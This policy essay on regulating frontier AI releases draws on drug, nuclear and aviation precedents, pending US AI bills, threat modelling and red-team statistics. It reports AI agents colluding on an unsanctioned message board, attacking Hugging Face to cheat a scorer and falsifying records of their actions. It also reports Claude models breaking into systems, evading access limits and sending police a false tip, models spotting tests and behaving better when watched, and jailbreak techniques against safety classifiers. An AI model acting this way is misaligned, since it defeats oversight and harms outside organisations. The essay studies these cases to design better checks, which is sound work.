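Critics also argue that officials underestimate *C_r*. If an approved drug kills people, newspapers name the reviewer, but patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely learn that it existed. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after Congress tightened the law in 1962. Other economists have disputed how much of that fall the law caused. AI developers could reasonably make the same complaint.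 A six-month delay is a minor problem for a drug that will sell for decades, but it could last longer than a model's entire time as a market leader. The delay would also leave hospitals and software companies without a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

Officials can usually wait for more evidence before making a final decision. When the FDA turns down an application, it lists the deficiencies, and the company can fix them and apply again. More testing is worthwhile if it could change the decision and the delay would do less harm than the mistake the testing might prevent.

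### What the AI bills would require

Congress had passed none of the main AI safety bills by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three serious proposals. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the FRONTIER Act, has two versions. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) covers the introduction of the original version in July.

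| Bill | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 | How officials or verifiers would judge a model | Approval required before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text (H.R. 9925) | Jay Obernolte (R), with Lori Trahan (D) and others | Introduced on 23 July | Whether its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Published without Obernolte's formal support | No binding federal safety standards | No, but officials could block a dangerous model |
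| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (D) | Announced on 3 December | Evaluation by independent verifiers | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Discussion draft | Government tests against government standards | The commerce secretary could block release |

The U.S. House of Representatives' July *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most explicit standard. A developer reaches "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" when its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful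 human oversight in certain harmful ways, or escaping control.

This resembles the FDA's test, but it compares the model's total benefits with its total risk, so a model with poor safeguards could pass. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits and an expected catastrophic loss of $30 billion, and a $1 billion classifier would cut that loss to $5 billion. The model would pass even without the classifier. A drug company can't use a medicine's success against cancer to justify its dangers as a sleeping pill, but under this test the developer of a general-purpose model could use the benefits of every essay and spreadsheet to offset the risk of a pandemic.

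The definition would also have complicated Anthropic's defence in June. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so Anthropic could not have used that exclusion by pointing to what other models could do. It would have had to argue instead that the help failed a separate part of the definition, which requires that it be "not publicly available". A court could plausibly accept or reject that argument.

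The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan describes the July standard as the benchmark for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would assess the largest developers. An official would decide whether a verifier's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the standard, but no official would apply the standard to a model before its release. Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way objects to this arrangement in *Check Before Launch* (2026), noting that neither the July bill nor the earlier draft requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public.

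It is also unclear what would happen if a model failed. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) raised this problem with the June draft, under which a developer might hire an auditor, open its records and then ignore the auditor's advice. The July bill requires verifiers to propose a procedure for corrective action, but the power to stop a model depends on an "imminent catastrophic risk". In a hearing on such an order, the commerce secretary must justify it, so the developer would win if the evidence of imminent danger were evenly balanced. A model could therefore fail the benefit test and stay on sale while the developer and verifier argued over repairs.

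Supporters of the bill have a reasonable case for this restraint. The Office of Congressman Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the bill as a way to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". A government that must prove imminent danger also cannot easily punish a company it dislikes, which is a protection worth having after the Fable directive.

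The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced (Targeted News Service), would reverse the default. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would, in effect, formalise what the Trump administration already does. They say approval would be needed but give no test for granting it. If the test is loose, the public would learn little more from a licence than it did from Lutnick's announcement.

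The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the FAA's approach. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide release. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months because the rules would have to be written first.

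Two other proposals remained less developed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes September talks among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge those blocks in court. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which the Commerce Department would ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). Neely welcomes a test that courts can enforce but warns that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet.

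### Which standard suits safeguards?

Weighing benefit against risk is appealing because it follows the decision rule and makes officials consider what is lost when they refuse approval. But it works best when the same person gets the benefit and runs the risk. A cancer patient can read the warnings and decide that the treatment is worth it. People who might die in an AI-assisted attack don't get to decide whether a model's benefits justify the risk to them.

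The history of OxyContin shows how badly the approach can go when the danger comes from misuse. The FDA approved the painkiller in 1995. Each tablet held a large dose of oxycodone that it released slowly, and according to the original label, this slow release was believed to reduce the risk of abuse. Users soon learned to crush the tablets and get the whole dose at once. In effect, the FDA had accepted a safeguard without good evidence that it would hold against people trying to defeat it. The drug's real benefits to patients had no bearing on whether the tablets could withstand tampering.

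Fixed rules avoid arguments about benefits and hold rival developers to the same requirements. Equal treatment matters because Sexton and others suspect that the government's quarrel with Anthropic influenced its treatment of Fable. Developers would also know in advance what to build, and a court could check whether an official had applied the rules fairly. But fixed tests are harder to rely on for AI safeguards than for aircraft parts, because attackers adapt. A jailbreaker can study a published test for gaps, and a developer can train a classifier to pass that test without making it much better at anything else. The 787 battery shows that even a good rule doesn't protect people if officials accept weak proof of compliance.

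A minimum safety standard protects bystanders. However useful the model, its developer would have to show that the safeguards meet the standard, and could not use gains in office productivity to justify a higher chance of a pandemic. But "adequate" can mean almost anything, so a nervous regulator could set the standard so high that no model passes, and refusing approval can also lead to deaths. When opposition and regulation stopped utilities from building reactors, some of them burned coal instead, and air pollution from coal kills people every year. Regulators don't have to count those deaths when deciding whether a reactor provides adequate protection. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by blocking a well-guarded American model while attackers and ordinary users turned to one with published weights and no effective safeguards.

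The floor is still the best starting point, provided that the regulator openly weighs *C_a* against *C_r* when setting it. For each class of model and user, the regulator would publish its estimates of both and the level of confidence that follows from them. Harm that people could easily cause with existing tools would not count towards *C_a*. Officials would then require that level of confidence for each model without reconsidering how useful the model is. This departs from the NRC's law, under which cost cannot influence the floor. But a regulator that accepts any risk has to decide how much is too much, and it is better to do so in public.

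Fixed tests could then be the usual way to show that a model meets the floor. Officials could add special conditions for new capabilities and require something like the FAA's "no unsafe feature" finding to cover attacks that the tests missed. They could demand more than the floor only if the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. For instance, if Fable 5's old safeguards had already met the floor, the government should have had to show that the new classifier's benefits justified blocking more harmless requests.

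The finding might read: "The developer has shown, with reasonable assurance, that these safeguards will prevent the specified attackers from gaining material uplift towards mass harm, for the users and functions this authorisation covers." Amazon's report showed little uplift, so under that wording it would probably not have been enough to reject Fable 5's safeguards. Whether AISI's partial success should have kept the model off the market depends on whether the specified attackers include a team as skilled as AISI's.

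## The threat that safeguards must withstand

Nobody had specified which attackers Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to stop, so the launch evidence supported opposite conclusions. The public contest results suggested the safeguards were strong, while AISI's partial success suggested they were not strong enough.

People who test safes avoid this problem by specifying the attacker. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates a safe TL-30 if skilled technicians with common power tools can't get into it in 30 minutes of work. Such a safe is adequate for a jeweller whose alarm brings the police in ten minutes, but not for the owner of a remote cabin that the police would take more than 30 minutes to reach.

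### The nuclear design basis threat

A design basis threat is a written description of the attacker that a protection system must be able to defeat. The NRC has had one in its regulations since 1979, and nuclear plants must defend against it "with high assurance".

The current text, *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, covers sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. The attackers it describes have military training, are "willing to kill or be killed", and know which equipment to destroy. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, and they may come by land or water, in one group or several. An insider may give them information, or disable alarms and join the attack. Plants must also prepare for an internal threat, bombs in vehicles and boats, and a cyberattack.

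The public rule doesn't give the number of attackers. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it was three in the 1990s, plus one "passive" insider who could supply information but not take part. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers attacked in four teams. The NRC then required plants to prepare for a stronger threat. It keeps the details secret, but plant operators know them and must defeat mock attacks based on them.

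Writing down the threat also makes its limits visible. World Nuclear News reported that the NRC's 2007 revision covered attacks from land, water and the internet but not from the air. A separate regulation excuses plant owners from defending against attacks by a foreign state. The federal government is responsible for stopping those attacks and hijacked airliners.

Critics object to how the NRC sets this limit. The commission has described the threat it uses as the largest it can reasonably expect a private guard force to defeat, which is partly a judgement about guards and budgets. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC staff had sought the industry's views while still assessing the threat, which created an appearance of industry influence.

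An AI regulator would face the same pressure, because developers know more than anyone about how people attack their models. The regulator should first ask intelligence agencies to describe the likely attackers, and only then ask developers which of those attackers they can stop. If no developer can stop a particular attacker, the finding should record the remaining danger.

### Writing one for an AI model

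Developers already describe potential attackers in their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares twelve of these policies. OpenAI's "High" level for biology concerned a "novice" with a basic technical background who wants to create a known threat. One of Anthropic's levels concerned models that could help "moderately resourced state programs". These descriptions help a developer decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but they don't specify how long attackers would spend trying to get past the safeguards or how many accounts they would use.

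A design basis threat for a public release would need that detail. It might begin with two attackers, using illustrative figures:

| | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | One person with a science degree and one experienced jailbreaker | Four professional hackers, one of them an experienced jailbreaker |
| Money | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Time | Six months | Three months, full time |
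| Accounts | 50 under false names | 500, including some stolen from verified customers |
| Other tools | Any public model, and software that writes and retries prompts | The same |
| Inside help | None | Someone who describes the safeguards but does not disable them |
| Target harm | An attack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people | An attack that could cause more than $1 billion in damage |

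Time and accounts matter because a jailbreaker can fail thousands of times with little risk, unlike someone attacking a power station. If a developer closes an account after three blocked requests, a team with 500 accounts can fail 1,500 times. Four people working full time for three months would put in about 1,900 hours, nearly twice the effort Anthropic estimated for its public contest.

Fable 5's original safeguards might have failed against the cyber team in the table, which would have three months to build on what AISI's testers achieved in a few days. The same evidence would support approval if the threat were one person with a single account and a free weekend.

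Describing the target harm precisely also helps ordinary users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It later rewrote the detailed rules its classifier learns from, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm, but it doesn't say how many get through, which an official would also need to know.

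The hardest choice is whether the threat should include a foreign intelligence service. Officials defended the June directive partly by pointing to foreign adversaries. But a state with many skilled staff could probably get past any classifier that still left the model useful to the public, or it could steal the weights and avoid the classifier.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines a system of mandatory security standards that includes protection against nation-states. That level is sensible for model weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. The regulator could set a lower level for jailbreaks, because a developer can patch them and because requiring a public product's classifiers to stop a state would probably amount to banning the product. If a state's misuse of some function would be intolerable, the developer should keep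 that function out of the public product.

### Measuring what the safeguards hold back

Officials also need to know what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards. Testers measure this with the safeguards switched off, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network, because a model that refuses a task might otherwise look like one that can't do it.

A model can also fail because it lacks tools, time or a second try. Testers therefore try to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation, and seven of the twelve policies that METR compared commit to it. If a model completes an attack in 10% of independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. Many benchmarks score only the first try, so they understate the danger from an attacker who can easily retry.

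Researchers learn what people can do with a model by running uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic ran one for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, giving participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards, so it launched the model with them.

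Turning a good written plan into a weapon is still difficult. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet with AI models for practical laboratory tasks that together resembled a method for producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

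Those percentages correspond to about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The result is mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about a model released a year later.

Anthropic says its assessments showed that Fable 5 could provide "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon, but the announcement gives no study design or numbers. The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025, so a similar trial of a new model wouldn't fit into the government's 30-day review. Officials would have to start earlier or rely on written tests and trials of older models.

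The cyber evidence has larger numbers but fewer human participants. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure how well a model writes exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Epoch found that Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

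Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because testers had run some benchmarks on an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic released. A finding should therefore identify the exact model version tested for each result.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in usage credits at the time, so some of the rise may have come from more searching. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Amazon's June report was mostly about finding flaws, where the advantage of Mythos-class models was least clear.

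Officials who rely on benchmarks can also misjudge who benefits from a model. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users found results still depended on skilled people directing the model and checking its work. A professional hacker might therefore gain much more from the model than a novice would, a difference that its benchmark score does not show.

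Results also go out of date quickly. Quinn reported that AISI's researchers could not determine whether Mythos Preview could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. Within eight months, GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, whose defences had been reviewed by professionals.

### When weaker models can do the same

In June Anthropic argued that Amazon's bypass was minor because weaker models could produce the same output. It has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks that builds in this comparison. According to Anthropic, a jailbreak would score higher if it:

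- gives the attacker more than existing tools do, including weaker AI models;
- works for many different harmful tasks;
- takes little effort to turn into an attack; and
- is easy to find or learn.

Under this proposal, the score for the same leak would fall as other models improved.

The argument is sound when the attacker has a substitute, such as a freely downloadable model that would explain the same flaw just as well.

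The comparison has to include how often each model succeeds, not just whether it can. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.8 could build working attacks, but Mythos 5 did so ten times as often. A comparison based on one successful output would not show that difference.

Whether anyone monitors use of the substitute also matters. If it is another company's hosted model, that company may notice the attacker and close the account, whereas an attacker using published weights can work unobserved.

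A leak may provide dangerous help even if it adds nothing new. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 describes real attackers who misused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of their operations, and argues that AI's help across a whole attack is a greater risk than its ability to write exploits. A leak that provides as much help as those models would therefore be comparable to tools that criminals already find useful.

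Comparing a new model with the best available one becomes a much weaker test when officials use it repeatedly. Suppose they accept any model that makes a certain attack up to 20% more likely to succeed than the best available model does. Each approved model then becomes the baseline for the next. After five releases, the attack could be about 2.5 times as likely to succeed (1.2^5), and after ten, about 6.2 times as likely, an increase officials might never have approved in one step.

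Two developers can also each dismiss a leak because the other's model has the same weakness. Each is right that fixing only its own model would achieve little, but a regulator with power over both could tell both to fix the weakness. The July text of the FRONTIER Act partly closes this loophole by not counting other foundation models as public sources.

Some developers have used a fixed baseline instead of a rising one. METR records that OpenAI's biology threshold measured help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's measured it against a world without generative AI. But with a fixed baseline, evaluators will eventually count help that anyone can already get from downloadable tools as a new model's contribution. Refusing to approve that model would deprive its users of large benefits without protecting anyone.

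Officials could combine the two approaches by counting a tool as "available" only if they have no practical way to withdraw it or make it safer. That would include textbooks and published weights but exclude a hosted model from another American developer. Officials should also report the total increase in risk since a fixed date, so that Congress can see how small increases have added up. If most of the increase comes from published weights, the government will need other protections, such as faster software repairs and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

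### The model as a possible insider

The nuclear rule covers an attacker who already works at the plant. An AI model also works inside the systems that need protection, often with access to passwords, files and the internet. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions. Of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI explicitly listed misalignment or loss of control as a threat.

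In July 2026 OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents, copies of AI models that can take actions by themselves. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

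OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. The agents joined the attack to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some falsified record of what an agent had done. METR saw only small cases, but could not rule out having missed better-hidden ones.

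Some of METR's findings are less alarming. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI says the main model was an internal prototype that it did not intend to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the tests, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

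The prototype's role points to a gap in approving releases. The agents set up their message board on 8 July, the same day Axios reported the government's "green light" for GPT-5.6. Even a perfect finding about GPT-5.6's public safeguards would not have covered an unreleased model that was attacking another company. A government that wants protection from models as well as from their users needs a threat description that applies during development.

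Copies of a model can also defeat a common protection against human insiders. Banks and nuclear facilities often require two people to approve a dangerous action. If each person independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that both are corrupt is 1 in 10,000. But two copies of one model may share a fault, in which case the chance that both have it could stay close to 1%. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

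Claude models have broken into real systems as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which they gained unauthorised access during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A wider search of about 481 million found no others of similar or greater severity.

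The models had been told that nothing was real, but Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Anthropic adds that the models stuck to the exercises, never tried to hide evidence and sometimes attempted to stop. It considers such offensive actions unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

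A month later, Anthropic reported milder problems from its tests and everyday use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House.

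On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a form to the Philadelphia police with a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. It was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

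Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than Mythos 5, so a threshold based on hacking skill would never have flagged it as dangerous. Yet it acted on the outside world when its instructions had a gap. Doing so took very little skill, although it caused little harm in this case.

### Why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence

Showing that a developer's next model behaves well in thousands of tests is a weaker answer to these incidents if the model can tell that it is being tested. The Decoder describes a study in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 at telling tests from real use on tasks where it acted as an agent, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test and worked to get around it. There is little reason to expect the successors of these older models to be worse at spotting tests.

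A model's recognition that it is being evaluated matters most if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found evidence that OpenAI models secretly broke rules less often when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not.

An example shows how much this could weaken a test. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would behave harmfully in real use. A safe model passes the test 99% of the time, while a harmful one passes 20% of the time if it thinks the situation is real. If neither recognises the test, a pass should lower the official's estimate from 10% to about 2%.

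Now suppose the harmful model recognises 95% of tests and behaves like a safe model whenever it does. It will pass about 95% of the time, so a pass lowers the official's estimate of the probability that the model is harmful only from 10% to 9.6%. Running thousands of similar tests wouldn't help much, because the model could recognise those too.

Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss than good behaviour, although a model may break rules because it believes its actions have no real consequences. The false police tip and the attack on Hugging Face affected real organisations, which makes them more informative than most simulated failures. Developers can make tests more realistic, but they can't easily prove that a capable model believed the situation was real.

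A design basis threat should therefore include the model itself. For a product that runs agents, the threat might be 1,000 copies of the model that can communicate with one another, hold every password the product gives them, and try to complete an impossible task by forbidden means. The developer would have to show that its access limits and monitoring would stop them, without relying on the model's good intentions.

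## What red-team tests must show

A red team plays the attackers in the threat description and tries to defeat the safeguards. If testers spend 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the safeguards may be strong, but the testers may also have been mediocre, or the rules may have kept them from doing what a criminal would do.

In February 2025, the UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposed a procedure for producing better evidence. A developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards, documents evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI also wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or assess it.

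Stating the requirement before testing is valuable because a developer that has already seen the results can usually find a requirement those results meet. But the principles are voluntary and leave the decision to the developer. An official would have to turn them into pass-or-fail conditions for a test.

### Conditions for a useful test

Testers should attack the exact system that customers will use, with the same model version, classifiers and settings. Anthropic's public contest before the Fable 5 launch did not meet this standard because contestants attacked an older model with similar safeguards.

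Small differences between the system tested and the system deployed can matter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the dangerous answers, but a software error let the model send up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) before it stopped. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the error.

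The same model can also have different safeguards on different platforms. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, by researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends judging adequacy separately for each major deployment. Anthropic offered Fable 5 through its own apps and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so an official would have needed to know whether the safeguards were the same on all of them.

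Testers also have to adapt their attacks to the defence. A fixed test, which runs a list of prepared jailbreaks, is easy to run and repeat, so it works well for checking that an update hasn't broken anything. But adaptive attackers have beaten defences that passed fixed tests, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

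Testers need to know how the safeguards work so that they can adapt quickly. A real attacker might spend months working this out or get it from an insider, but testers rarely have that long. Anthropic described its system's design to the testers in the 2025 trial. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with British and American government testers in a similar way, including by giving them deep access to their systems.

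Rewards affect how hard people try. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in the 2025 trial and later up to $25,000 on another unreleased system. Those prizes are decent for a hobbyist but small compared with the millions a gang might expect to extort. A test report should therefore state what the testers stood to gain, as well as their skills, tools and hours worked.

The developer should report every test, including those its safeguards failed. Suppose a weak system has a 30% chance of passing any one test. If the developer runs five independent tests, the system has an 83% chance of passing at least one, and the developer could publish only the passes. Drug companies used to withhold failed trials in much the same way, and American law now requires them to register most trials publicly. An AI developer could register each red-team test with the regulator before it starts,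 including the questions, the pass mark and the planned end date.

### The trials of Anthropic's classifiers

For the 2025 trial, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws). About 183 actively took part. They tried to get Claude to answer ten set questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of the same model's answers without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the trial, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

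None of the 113 reports that testers submitted contained answers to all ten questions. Many of the best-scoring attacks exploited weaknesses in the grading more than weaknesses in the safeguards. Some testers reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points because of their length. The easiest question was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four, so a developer could change the result considerably by choosing different questions.

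The system they attacked was also far from usable, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built a version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but it tested that version with automated attacks. An official could not fairly have counted the 4,720 hours spent attacking the first system as evidence for the second.

In the same month that it published these results, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. According to its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats. For the first five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight test questions. Four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had planned a five-day test, it would have reported that nobody succeeded on all eight.

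Anthropic notes that the demonstration was in some ways easier for attackers than real life would be. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not patch its classifiers during the week. Those are fair points, although a trained chemist would need the grader less. Anthropic also had to decide which of the four successes were universal, and it judged one to be borderline. The contest produced one, two or four serious failures depending on the definition, which is a good reason to settle the definition beforehand.

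The newest published trials cover four systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the oldest checked requests and answers separately. Testers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model answer in code words. The newer classifiers read each answer together with the request that led to it. The final version first screens every exchange using signals from inside the model, which takes very little computation, and sends about 5.5% of exchanges, the most suspicious ones, to a separate classifier.

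Testers again tried to get the model to answer eight weapons questions. In the table, a "serious" jailbreak got it to answer at least six of them with at least half an unguarded model's score, and a universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
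| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Internal signals, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. It also needed only a small fraction of the computing power of the others, so developers have less reason to leave it out. But its rate is based on a single successful jailbreak. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the oldest one, testers would have expected to find 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards along the way. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

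The third system had a clean record in the bounty, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that better-equipped experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the same safeguards, using automated tools and substantial effort. An official who saw only the bounty results would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the safeguards.

Counting only universal jailbreaks can hide problems too. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic set this goal in 2025, because a jailbreak that got the model to answer only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. His objection is strongest for questions whose answers are dangerous on their own. A test report should therefore show which questions the model answered, and how completely, as well as the overall verdict.

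### How long experts need

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The time its experts take to find one, which AISI also measures, is therefore more informative than whether they find one.

An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique that got one model to help with biological misuse. Getting the same kind of result from a model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new technique. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

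Progress has been uneven, however. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies contrasts the five hours needed for a biological misuse jailbreak with the 10 minutes needed for other harmful content. AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. Safeguards get stronger when developers work on them, so an official can't assume that a more capable model will be better guarded.

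The Decoder reports that in 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 records that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. The US government cleared GPT-5.6 in July, less than a month after it had suspended Fable 5 over what appears to have been a much narrower bypass. The two decisions do not appear to follow a consistent standard for judging red-team results.

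Officials can compare a red-team test with the specified threat by measuring both in hours of expert time. The illustrative cyber team described earlier has about 1,900 hours, so a safeguard that lasts six hours against a similar team would not stop it. The developer would have to rely on detecting the attack and responding.

A single measurement is also imprecise. If each hour of work has the same chance of producing a jailbreak, one team's success after seven hours is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average time anywhere from about two hours to more than 270. Several teams should attack the same system separately, and the report should state how long each team worked, including teams that ran out of time before succeeding.

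### What a clean test proves

When testers find nothing, a simple calculation shows how much an official can conclude. Suppose each attempt has the same probability *p* of getting past the safeguards, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest leak rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set that chance to 5%:

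(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, an official who sees no leaks in 3,000 attempts can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The 2,000 failed submissions in Anthropic's private contest on Fable 5 would support a rate below 0.15%.

A low attack success rate can still be dangerous because attackers can try again. If 1% of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

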